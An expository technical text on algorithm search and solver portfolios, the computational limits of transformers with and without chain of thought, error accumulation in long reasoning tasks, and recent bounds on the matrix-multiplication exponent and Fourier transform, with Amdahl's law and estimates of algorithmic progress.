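Optimality up to a constant is easy to prove, because running every program guarantees it, but practical ability depends on making the constant small. In Levin's search, the factor 2ˡ is the reciprocal of the share of time that the right program receives. If that program takes a millisecond to run, knowledge that raises its share from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ shortens the search from 4 × 10¹⁹ years to 17 minutes.

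A solver can gain such knowledge by keeping its earlier solutions. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit pieces, each of which solves a smaller problem whose solution can be checked separately. Universal search can find the pieces one at a time in about an hour and a half. If the solver stores them in a library of 16 routines, four bits can name each one, so a program that calls all five needs about 20 bits and takes another 17 minutes to find.

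Jürgen Schmidhuber's system in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reuses programs in this way. After practising on a simpler kind of task, it found a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 discs. The 30-disc puzzle takes more than a billion moves. The method depends on the order of the tasks, because stored programs help only if later solutions use parts of them.

Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field. They attribute progress to better priors, rules of thumb, and models that shrink the space to search. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text from the internet can be seen as a limited approximation of universal compression. Much of the computation needed to find common patterns then happens during training, before a new problem arises.

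### Solver portfolios

Instead of running all programs, a practical system can use a portfolio of a few good solvers. John Rice described the task of choosing among algorithms in 1976. A well-known example is SATzilla, which Lin Xu and colleagues developed for SAT and which won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. It handles a formula in four steps:

1. Run one or two solvers briefly, in case the formula is easy.
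2. Measure features of the formula, such as the number of clauses per variable and the results of short trial searches.
3. Use records of earlier runs to predict from these features how long each solver would take.
4. Run the solver with the shortest predicted time, and move on to the next if it crashes.

The amount of data needed to learn to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that when 20,000 test examples are used to pick one of 100 million models by accuracy, the chosen model's measured accuracy has a more than 99% chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. The same calculation applies if we score solvers by the fraction of instances they solve within a time limit. It assumes that future instances come from the same source as the test examples, and for this reason Wolpert and Macready warn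 against generalising from results on a few sample problems.

### Dividing the time

When predictions are unreliable, a system can run several solvers side by side. Each way of dividing time among them caps how much the system can lose.

| Division of time among k solvers | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | At most k times as long as the fastest solver |
| A share w for one solver | At most 1/w times as long as that solver |
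| Half for the predicted best, and half divided equally among all k | At most twice as long as the predicted best, and at most 2k times as long as the fastest |

With ten solvers, the mixed rule in the last row takes at most twice as long as trusting the prediction, and at most 20 times as long as the fastest solver if the prediction is badly wrong. It is a sensible default when running times differ by factors of thousands, but it suits a strict deadline less well. If the limit is 1,000 seconds and the right solver needs 600, that solver will miss the deadline if it gets only half the time.

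One randomised solver can also act as a portfolio, because its choices differ from run to run. Suppose a run finishes in one second with probability 10% and otherwise takes an hour. Letting the first run finish takes 54 minutes on average, while restarting the solver every second until a run finishes takes ten seconds. When nobody knows the best time to restart, a solver can use run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that this schedule's expected time is at most about a logarithmic factor longer than that of the best possible one.

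### How a portfolio fails

We can test a portfolio by comparing it with two other ways of solving the same new instances. One always uses the solver with the best average time, and the other is an imaginary system that picks the fastest solver for each instance. If these take 1,000 and 200 seconds on average and the portfolio takes 400, it achieves three-quarters of the possible saving. If it takes 1,000 seconds or more, its predictions are not helping. On easy instances, measuring the features used to choose a solver may take longer than solving the problem.

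If a solver runs far beyond its predicted time, the instance is often unlike those in the records, and the system should switch to dividing time evenly among the solvers. If no solver makes progress, they may all share the same weakness. For example, ten clause-learning solvers with different settings will all be slow on a large pigeonhole formula, because Haken's theorem applies to each of them. Adding one solver that can count would help far more than adding ten more of the same kind.

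A portfolio of solvers that stops at the first answer is only as reliable as how it checks answers. A faulty solver may be the first to report that no solution exists, so the system should ask for a proof of any such claim. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing a business plan, running more methods produces more candidates but does not show which is best.

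## Matching a language model's computation to a problem's difficulty

People can describe a problem to a large language model in ordinary words, so it is often the first solver they try on an unfamiliar task. We can predict some of its failures by comparing the computation it performs with the computation the problem requires.

### Computation in a single pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens by taking weighted averages, and a small network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The last layer produces the next token. The model adds this token to the text and runs again, so every new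 token takes one pass through the layers.

The amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the length of the text but not on how hard the question is. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) counted 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations whenever Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, processed a 17-token prompt. A request to explain renewable energy took exactly as many operations as an algebra problem.

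Most of these operations run in parallel, so we also need to know how many can happen one after another. Theorists study this with circuits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input's length. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers.

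Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass of a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. "Log-precision" means that for n tokens, each number inside the model has at most a constant times log n bits. Twenty bits are enough to identify any one of a million tokens. The proof replaces each layer with a threshold circuit of fixed depth, and the whole circuit has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

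TC⁰ lies within P, and most theorists believe it is smaller than P. If they are right, a single pass cannot solve every system of linear equations, a problem in P, and it cannot solve SAT or planning in general. However, nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P. The limit also concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a model may still solve small instances in one pass.

### What intermediate tokens add

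Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. We can find the ball by following the swaps in order, but theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for every n. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to handle one swap per pass.

Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, it began in 2022 as a way of prompting models, for example by asking them to "think step by step". OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which companies train to write out steps without being asked.

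*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of intermediate tokens it generates. The table combines these results with those in a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Intermediate tokens for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
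|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that needs a fixed number of states, such as the cup game, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any problem in P makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step, one token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so it works out the symbol under the head from these records. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, then finds the last time the head was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

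A language model that generates polynomially many tokens, taking polynomial time for each, runs in polynomial time overall. Solving an NP-complete problem therefore takes more than polynomially many tokens on the worst instances, unless P = NP. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T(n) intermediate tokens are enough for a transformer to evaluate any circuit with T(n) gates.

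Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention that gives some tokens equal weight and ignores the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026, without this assumption, that models with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be arbitrarily long. Bavandpour and colleagues calculated in 2025 the minimum number of intermediate tokens that various standard problems require. Other researchers study looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly without producing intermediate tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that these can carry out any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as chain of thought has steps.

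The TC⁰ bound holds for every setting of a transformer's weights, including any that training could find, whereas the result about P shows only that suitable weights exist. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to predict text or earn rewards on practice tasks, and it may settle on weights that work for inputs like those in training but fail on longer ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to connect the theorems with the behaviour of trained models.

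### The argument that models must fail on costly tasks

A language model's pass over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes about N²d operations. Sikka and Sikka argue that the model cannot carry out a task in its prompt that needs more steps than this. Their theorem states that a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that take n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They add that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks. Landymore notes in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

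The argument compares the cost of a whole task with the work behind a single token. A model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, polynomially many passes are enough for any problem in P, whether it takes n³ steps or n¹⁰. The proof also relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more than n² steps but does not show that any of Sikka and Sikka's examples do. Several of these examples fail for other reasons:

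- Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. But a prompt that writes out both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so a single pass already performs at least 4n⁴d operations.
- They say a model cannot work out how many strings of length k it is possible to make from n tokens. The answer is nᵏ, which takes only a few multiplications.
- They say that checking whether a tour of 20 towns is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. Bellman's method does it in about 400 million steps.

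Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. They argue that each pass is no more powerful than before, but they overlook that computation adds up over many passes. They also argue, correctly, that the token budget is far too small for many tasks. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. If a model uses ten tokens for each, it needs ten million tokens, far more than most models can write in one answer.

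A model that can run code avoids this problem. It can write a ten-line program to multiply matrices, which a computer will run in milliseconds. The length of a program does not limit how long it runs, so the model's work per token no longer limits the size of the task. The model can also pass a problem to an external tool, such as a SAT solver. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can do more than a single model. Their argument then applies only to a model that works alone with a fixed number of tokens.

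### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how well reasoning models solve puzzles of increasing size in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles and ran each model 25 times at each size. The main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code. A simulator checked every move.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Size at which accuracy fell to nearly zero |
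|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: move n discs to another peg, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 or 9 discs |
| Checkers Jumping: swap n red and n blue pieces along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing: ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | Mostly 3 pairs |
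| Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the stacks | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions while using fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they failed, they began to write fewer, although most of their token budget remained. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference on Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping.

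*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 discs but not for 13. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the researchers counted these instances as failures. The Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, which is an NP-hard problem, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

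Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs. The remaining failures are harder to attribute to the experiment's design. Lawsen acknowledges that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine discs, well within the token limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. But with eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, which suggests that they made mistakes rather than stopping early. Answer length is also unlikely to explain the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves.

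Lawsen's test shows that the models knew a method for Tower of Hanoi, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out without running a program. Shojaee and colleagues say they excluded code because they wanted to test that ability. Their results give someone who only needs the answer a reason to let the model write a program.

The experiments also show that the number of moves a puzzle takes poorly predicts whether a model will solve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of River Crossing with three or more pairs, so the model's training data may have included few of them.

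### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes s steps without a mistake with probability pˢ.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

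Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete about ten times as many steps. A method that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices can then handle only about three more choices.

Accumulating errors can look like a sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its Tower of Hanoi attempts with eight discs, which is what we would expect if it got 99.3% of moves right. At that accuracy, the expected success rate with nine discs falls to 3% because the number of moves doubles, so 25 attempts could easily all fail. But accumulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the error rate was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with ten discs, but made its first error before move 50 with twelve.

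*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a complete solution to the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves. Its system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move and provides only the information needed for that move, so a long record of earlier moves cannot cause errors. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition as a baseline, to remove errors that build up in the model's context.

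MAKER repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and there is only one alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99% and a lead of three votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 34%. A lead of four raises the chance to 99% and takes slightly more than four calls per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers, because they may signal faulty reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough.

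Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at each step. If a model tends to make the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. People also have to define the steps in advance, which is easy for Tower of Hanoi because a simple rule gives each move. Executing each step reliably doesn't reduce the number of steps in an exponential search.

### Tests from 2026

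Newer models do better, but they still solve fewer NP-complete problems than related problems in P. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of problems from 12 families, where one problem in each pair was in P and the other was NP-complete. On average, the models solved 63.8% of the problems in P and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones at the first attempt. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% and 68.4%. The gap remained in larger versions of Google's Gemma 3. The complexity class may not be the only cause, since individual instances of NP-complete problems can be easy and some problem statements may be less common in the models' training data. The test also compares different kinds of problem, so it does not measure how fast accuracy falls as instances of one NP-complete problem get larger.

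Other experiments vary instance size but use easier tasks. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on addition, bracket matching and similar tasks. The number of correct answers fell exponentially with instance size, as it would if errors accumulated at a steady rate. The length of correct answers grew as a power of instance size.

Models differ greatly in how quickly their performance declines as problems get longer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 remained nearly perfect on the longer proof problems, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 did poorly even on very small ones. Measuring one model therefore gives only weak evidence about another, including a later version of the same model.

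Making more attempts also helps, but slowly. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that each doubling of the number of samples raised accuracy by about five percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% would take 256 times as many samples.

### Choosing between reasoning, code and a solver

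To decide how to use a language model on a problem, we can go through four steps:

1. Estimate how many steps the best known method needs for an instance of this size.
2. Multiply by the number of tokens per step, and compare the result with the model's token budget.
3. Estimate the accuracy per step from small instances with known answers, and calculate pˢ.
4. If the number of tokens is too large or pˢ is too small, ask the model for a program. If a simple program would also take too long, have the model translate the problem for a dedicated solver.

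The table applies this to finding the shortest round trip, assuming ten tokens per step and 99.9% accuracy.

| Towns | Method | Steps | Tokens | Chance of no error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Add up and compare all 60 tours | 360 | 3,600 | 70% | Reasoning is possible, but code is safer |
| 15 | Bellman's method | 7.4 million | 74 million | Practically zero | Code, which takes milliseconds |
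| 1,000 | Bellman's method | 10³⁰⁷ | Too many to write | Practically zero | A dedicated solver |

These estimates assume that nobody corrects errors. If a program can check each step, the model can repeat any step that fails. At 99.9% accuracy, 1,000 steps then take about 1,001 attempts on average. Without such a check, the model can attempt each step several times and use the most common answer, provided it usually gets each step right.

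Reasoning is most useful when nobody can write the steps as a program, such as when a model must work out what a customer's vague request means. The model may have to turn the request into a precise problem before code or a solver can help. Mistakes in this translation are easy to miss, because a solver can give a correct answer to the wrong problem. Testing the program on small cases that can be solved by hand and checking the final answer against the original request can help catch these mistakes.

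## Estimating how much faster the shared operations can become

A language model multiplies many matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, to generate each token, and training a model takes vastly more of these multiplications. A faster way to multiply matrices would speed up nearly everything the model does, including any work on its own successor. The possible gain depends on how fast the computation required grows with the size of the matrices, on constant factors, and on the share of total time spent multiplying matrices.

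### Strassen's seven multiplications

Suppose we multiply a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The answer has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), so the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications. Strassen found in 1969 that these seven are enough:

- (a + d)(e + h)
- (c + d)e
- a(f − h)
- d(g − e)
- (a + b)h
- (c − a)(e + f)
- (b − d)(g + h)

For example, a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh, which is the top right entry. Similar sums give the other three.

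The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. We cut each matrix into four blocks and compute seven products of blocks, each by the same method. Doubling the side then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the number of multiplications grows like n^2.807, where 2.807 is log₂ 7. Strassen's method needs more additions, but adding large blocks takes far less time than multiplying them. For two matrices of side 1,024, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* counts 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 282,475,249 by Strassen's.

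### From 2.807 to 2.25

Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.376. Progress then almost stopped, and the best bound before October 2026 was 2.371177. For matrices of side 16,384, the improvement over those 36 years lowers the bound on n^ω by only about 4%.

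In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts that included a proof that ω is at most 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. The proof did not construct the algorithms, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit version that uses only integer arithmetic.

Pass's method starts from a way to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on, with only c multiplications. We multiply A by P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shift the results by 0, 1, 2, … powers of z and add them. Everything cancels except AP₁ and the product of A with the last polynomial, shifted by c powers of z. If c is large enough, these two do not overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and work out the other products one after another. The gap between the two also has room for part of one more product, so c multiplications give c + 2 results, though the polynomials become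 slightly longer.

Repeating this in many variables, and turning the polynomials into matrices, gives algorithms with any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is 2.367 for c = 10, already lower than the old record, and 2.261 for c = 100. It approaches 2.25 as c grows.

Other researchers have since derived the same upper bound, so it no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscript being correct. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues explain a proof that works over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends the result to circuits with integer coefficients.

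### What the exponent is worth at side 16,384

| Method | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 6.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Best bound before October 2026 | 2.371 | 9.8 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.0 × 10⁹ |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |

If we ignore constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means about 220 times fewer steps than Strassen's method. Most of that gain was already possible in theory, since the older bound gives a factor of 69.

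Constant factors can erase this speedup entirely. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps and C is more than about 220 times Strassen's constant, Strassen's method is faster at this size. If C were a million times Strassen's constant, the new method would overtake Strassen's only for matrices of side 58 billion, which have about 3 × 10²¹ entries each. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. The older record-holders had the same defect, and Quanta Magazine (2022) described them as of purely theoretical interest. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a comment that nobody has yet found a scenario where the 2.25 method is faster in practice.

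Even Strassen's method has limited use. It needs more memory and can increase rounding errors, and AI chips have circuits built for the schoolbook method. Each level of recursion also saves at most one-eighth of the multiplications, and the extra additions and data movement can easily outweigh that saving.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

A modest improvement in multiplying small matrices may be more useful than a much better exponent. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor adapted AlphaZero, its game-playing program, to look for such improvements. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that records which products of entries contribute to each entry of the answer. In each move, the program subtracts a pattern that one multiplication can produce. It wins when only zeros are left, so winning in fewer moves gives a method that uses fewer multiplications.

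Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to use 47, but only for binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind also reported methods that ran 10–20% faster than standard ones on particular chips. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* suspected that compiler quirks explained one of these speed-ups.

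DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, according to the company's announcement, as quoted by the Lean community (2025). Applying this method recursively lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to 2.792. For matrices of side 16,384, the method would take seven levels of recursion and use 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

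### The claim that 2.25 is the minimum

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a manuscript claiming that ω cannot be lower than 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the manuscript claims that any arithmetic circuit for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. The claim applies to circuits that treat the matrix entries as variables and compute every entry of the product exactly.

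The proof connects matrices to the seemingly unrelated problem of checking whether a list contains a repeated item. A network can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. OpenAI's manuscript argues that an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to merge many such networks into one smaller than a proven minimum. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving any lower bound above 2 for the exponent.

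This minimum for list-checking may be more important than the matrix result. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that it implies a lower bound for general Boolean circuits, which are built from logic gates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the circuit bound as n(log n)^a gates for some a > 0. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Zamir said that if the chance of someone settling P versus NP had been 1% the day before, it might now be 5%, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). A separate preprint on the circuit bound appeared on 4 December but had not been peer-reviewed.

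There is good evidence for the lower bound on ω, but the review is incomplete. OpenAI wrote a Lean proof, and three proof checkers accepted the version for circuits without division. Press accounts disagree about whether the Lean proof also covers circuits with division. Kasanmascheff reports that it covers them for the exponent, but that the bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each particular size has no formal proof. As of 26 November, the news site The File had searched for published assessments by outside mathematicians and found none.

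Two earlier episodes show why the Lean proof matters and why the manuscript still needs to be read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October. Xataka attributes the withdrawal to a sign error, and thezvi notes that their group had no Lean proofs. For the Navier–Stokes result, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thought the Lean code was probably a correct solution.

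In September 2026 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun published a preprint arguing that ω is exactly 2 over every field, which contradicts OpenAI's lower bound. OpenAI's claim is more credible because of its Lean proof, but unlike the upper bound, it still awaits expert review.

### What a matching lower bound leaves open

If the lower bound is correct, no system can find an exact method for all matrices with an exponent below 2.25, however intelligent it is. It can still look for savings elsewhere:

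- **Constant factors.** For 4 × 4 matrices, OpenAI's formula gives a minimum of only 12 multiplications, while AlphaEvolve's method uses 48. A program can also run faster with the same number of multiplications if it moves less data.
- **Precision.** Neural networks tolerate rounding, so a chip can use numbers with fewer bits. Halving the number of bits can roughly double the speed on suitable hardware.
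- **Structure.** If most entries are zero, or the entries follow a pattern, a program can skip much of the work.
- **The task itself.** A different network design may reach the same accuracy with fewer or smaller multiplications.

IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) likewise notes that ω describes matrices whose size tends to infinity, and that practical speed also depends on constants, memory access, parallel computing and hardware.

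### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform shows how much a problem's structure can reduce the number of steps needed to solve it. The transform breaks a list of n samples, such as points in a sound recording, into frequencies. It does this by multiplying the list by a fixed n × n matrix, which takes about n² steps in general. Because this matrix has a regular pattern, the fast Fourier transform needs only about n log n steps. For 2²⁰ samples (about a million), it takes about 21 million steps instead of a trillion.

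OpenAI claimed two improvements in 2026. The first, from September, lowered the power of the logarithm in the discrete Fourier transform's running time to very slightly below 1. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reduced the running time to n(log n)^(1 − 0.0030201659). Compared with n log n, this saves less than 1% for a million samples and less than 2% for 10⁸⁰, ignoring constant factors. Their Lean-checked result assumes a machine that calculates exactly with complex numbers of any size.

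OpenAI's second claim, made on 24 November, is much stronger. It describes circuits whose size grows as n times a power of log n, where the power can be any number above one-half. OpenAI also claims that no circuit of this kind can be smaller than a constant times n√(log n). Kasanmascheff reports that Lean proofs cover both bounds, but whether a circuit can reach n√(log n) is still open. For a million samples, log n is about 20, so the best possible gain over n log n is about √20, or 4.5-fold, ignoring constant factors.

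The model is a linear circuit, in which each gate multiplies two available values by fixed weights and adds the results. The weights can be arbitrarily large, which is essential. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the standard transform needs about n log n gates if the weights are bounded, as Ailon (2014) recounts in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*. The transform's determinant has size n^(n/2), and each gate with small weights can increase a related quantity by only a constant factor. Ailon's own bound implies that a circuit R times faster has to magnify rounding errors by a factor that grows with R. According to Root.cz, any practical benefit will depend on how efficiently the new method runs on real hardware.

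### Amdahl's law

Even a large speed-up in one operation has little effect if the operation takes up a small part of the total time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind what is now Amdahl's law. If an operation takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster.

| Share of time | Operation 2 times faster | 220 times faster | Infinitely fast |
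|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 69 | 100 |

If matrix multiplication took 90% of the time to train a network, the full gain from the new exponent would make training less than ten times faster. The operations that took the other 10% would then take up almost all the training time.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces for a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel 23% faster and shortened training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time. A second 23% speed-up would save about 0.8% of the original training time, and making the kernel infinitely fast would save about 5% in total.

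Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this is a small case of an AI system speeding up its own development. The improvement changed how the chip handles the work, not how many multiplications it performs, so it does not depend on the value of ω.

### Progress across many algorithms

Algorithms for problems other than matrix multiplication have improved at very different rates. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 algorithm families, each containing the methods for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For inputs of a million items, 30% of the families improved at least as fast as computer hardware. For a billion items, 43% did, because slower growth in running time matters more on larger inputs.

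Sherry and Thompson mainly compared growth rates, so a record-setting algorithm may count as progress even if nobody can use it in practice. Their figures can also miss progress on problems where the worst case has not changed, as with SAT solvers. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on computers from 20 years earlier. They found in 2020 that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

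AI systems now contribute to this progress. SATLUTION, which Nvidia researchers presented in 2025, uses language-model agents to rewrite whole SAT solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. The agents started from solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and tested each change for correctness and speed. The resulting programs solved a few percent more of the 2025 competition's formulas than that year's human-designed winners. This is an improvement on unfamiliar instances, but it doesn't make SAT easier in the worst case.

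### Efficiency gains in AI training

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in AI training by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues report estimates of about 3-fold a year for image recognition, similar rates for language, and about 6-fold for recent models across many benchmarks. Over ten years, a 3-fold yearly gain compounds to about 59,000-fold, and a 6-fold gain to about 60 million-fold.

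Each estimate is also very uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Prices are a poor substitute for these measurements. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 13-fold a year, but cheaper hardware and competition between companies caused part of that fall.

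The gain also depends on the size of the model, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small experiments. Their results, combined with figures from other papers, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation, much as Strassen's advantage grows with the size of the matrices.

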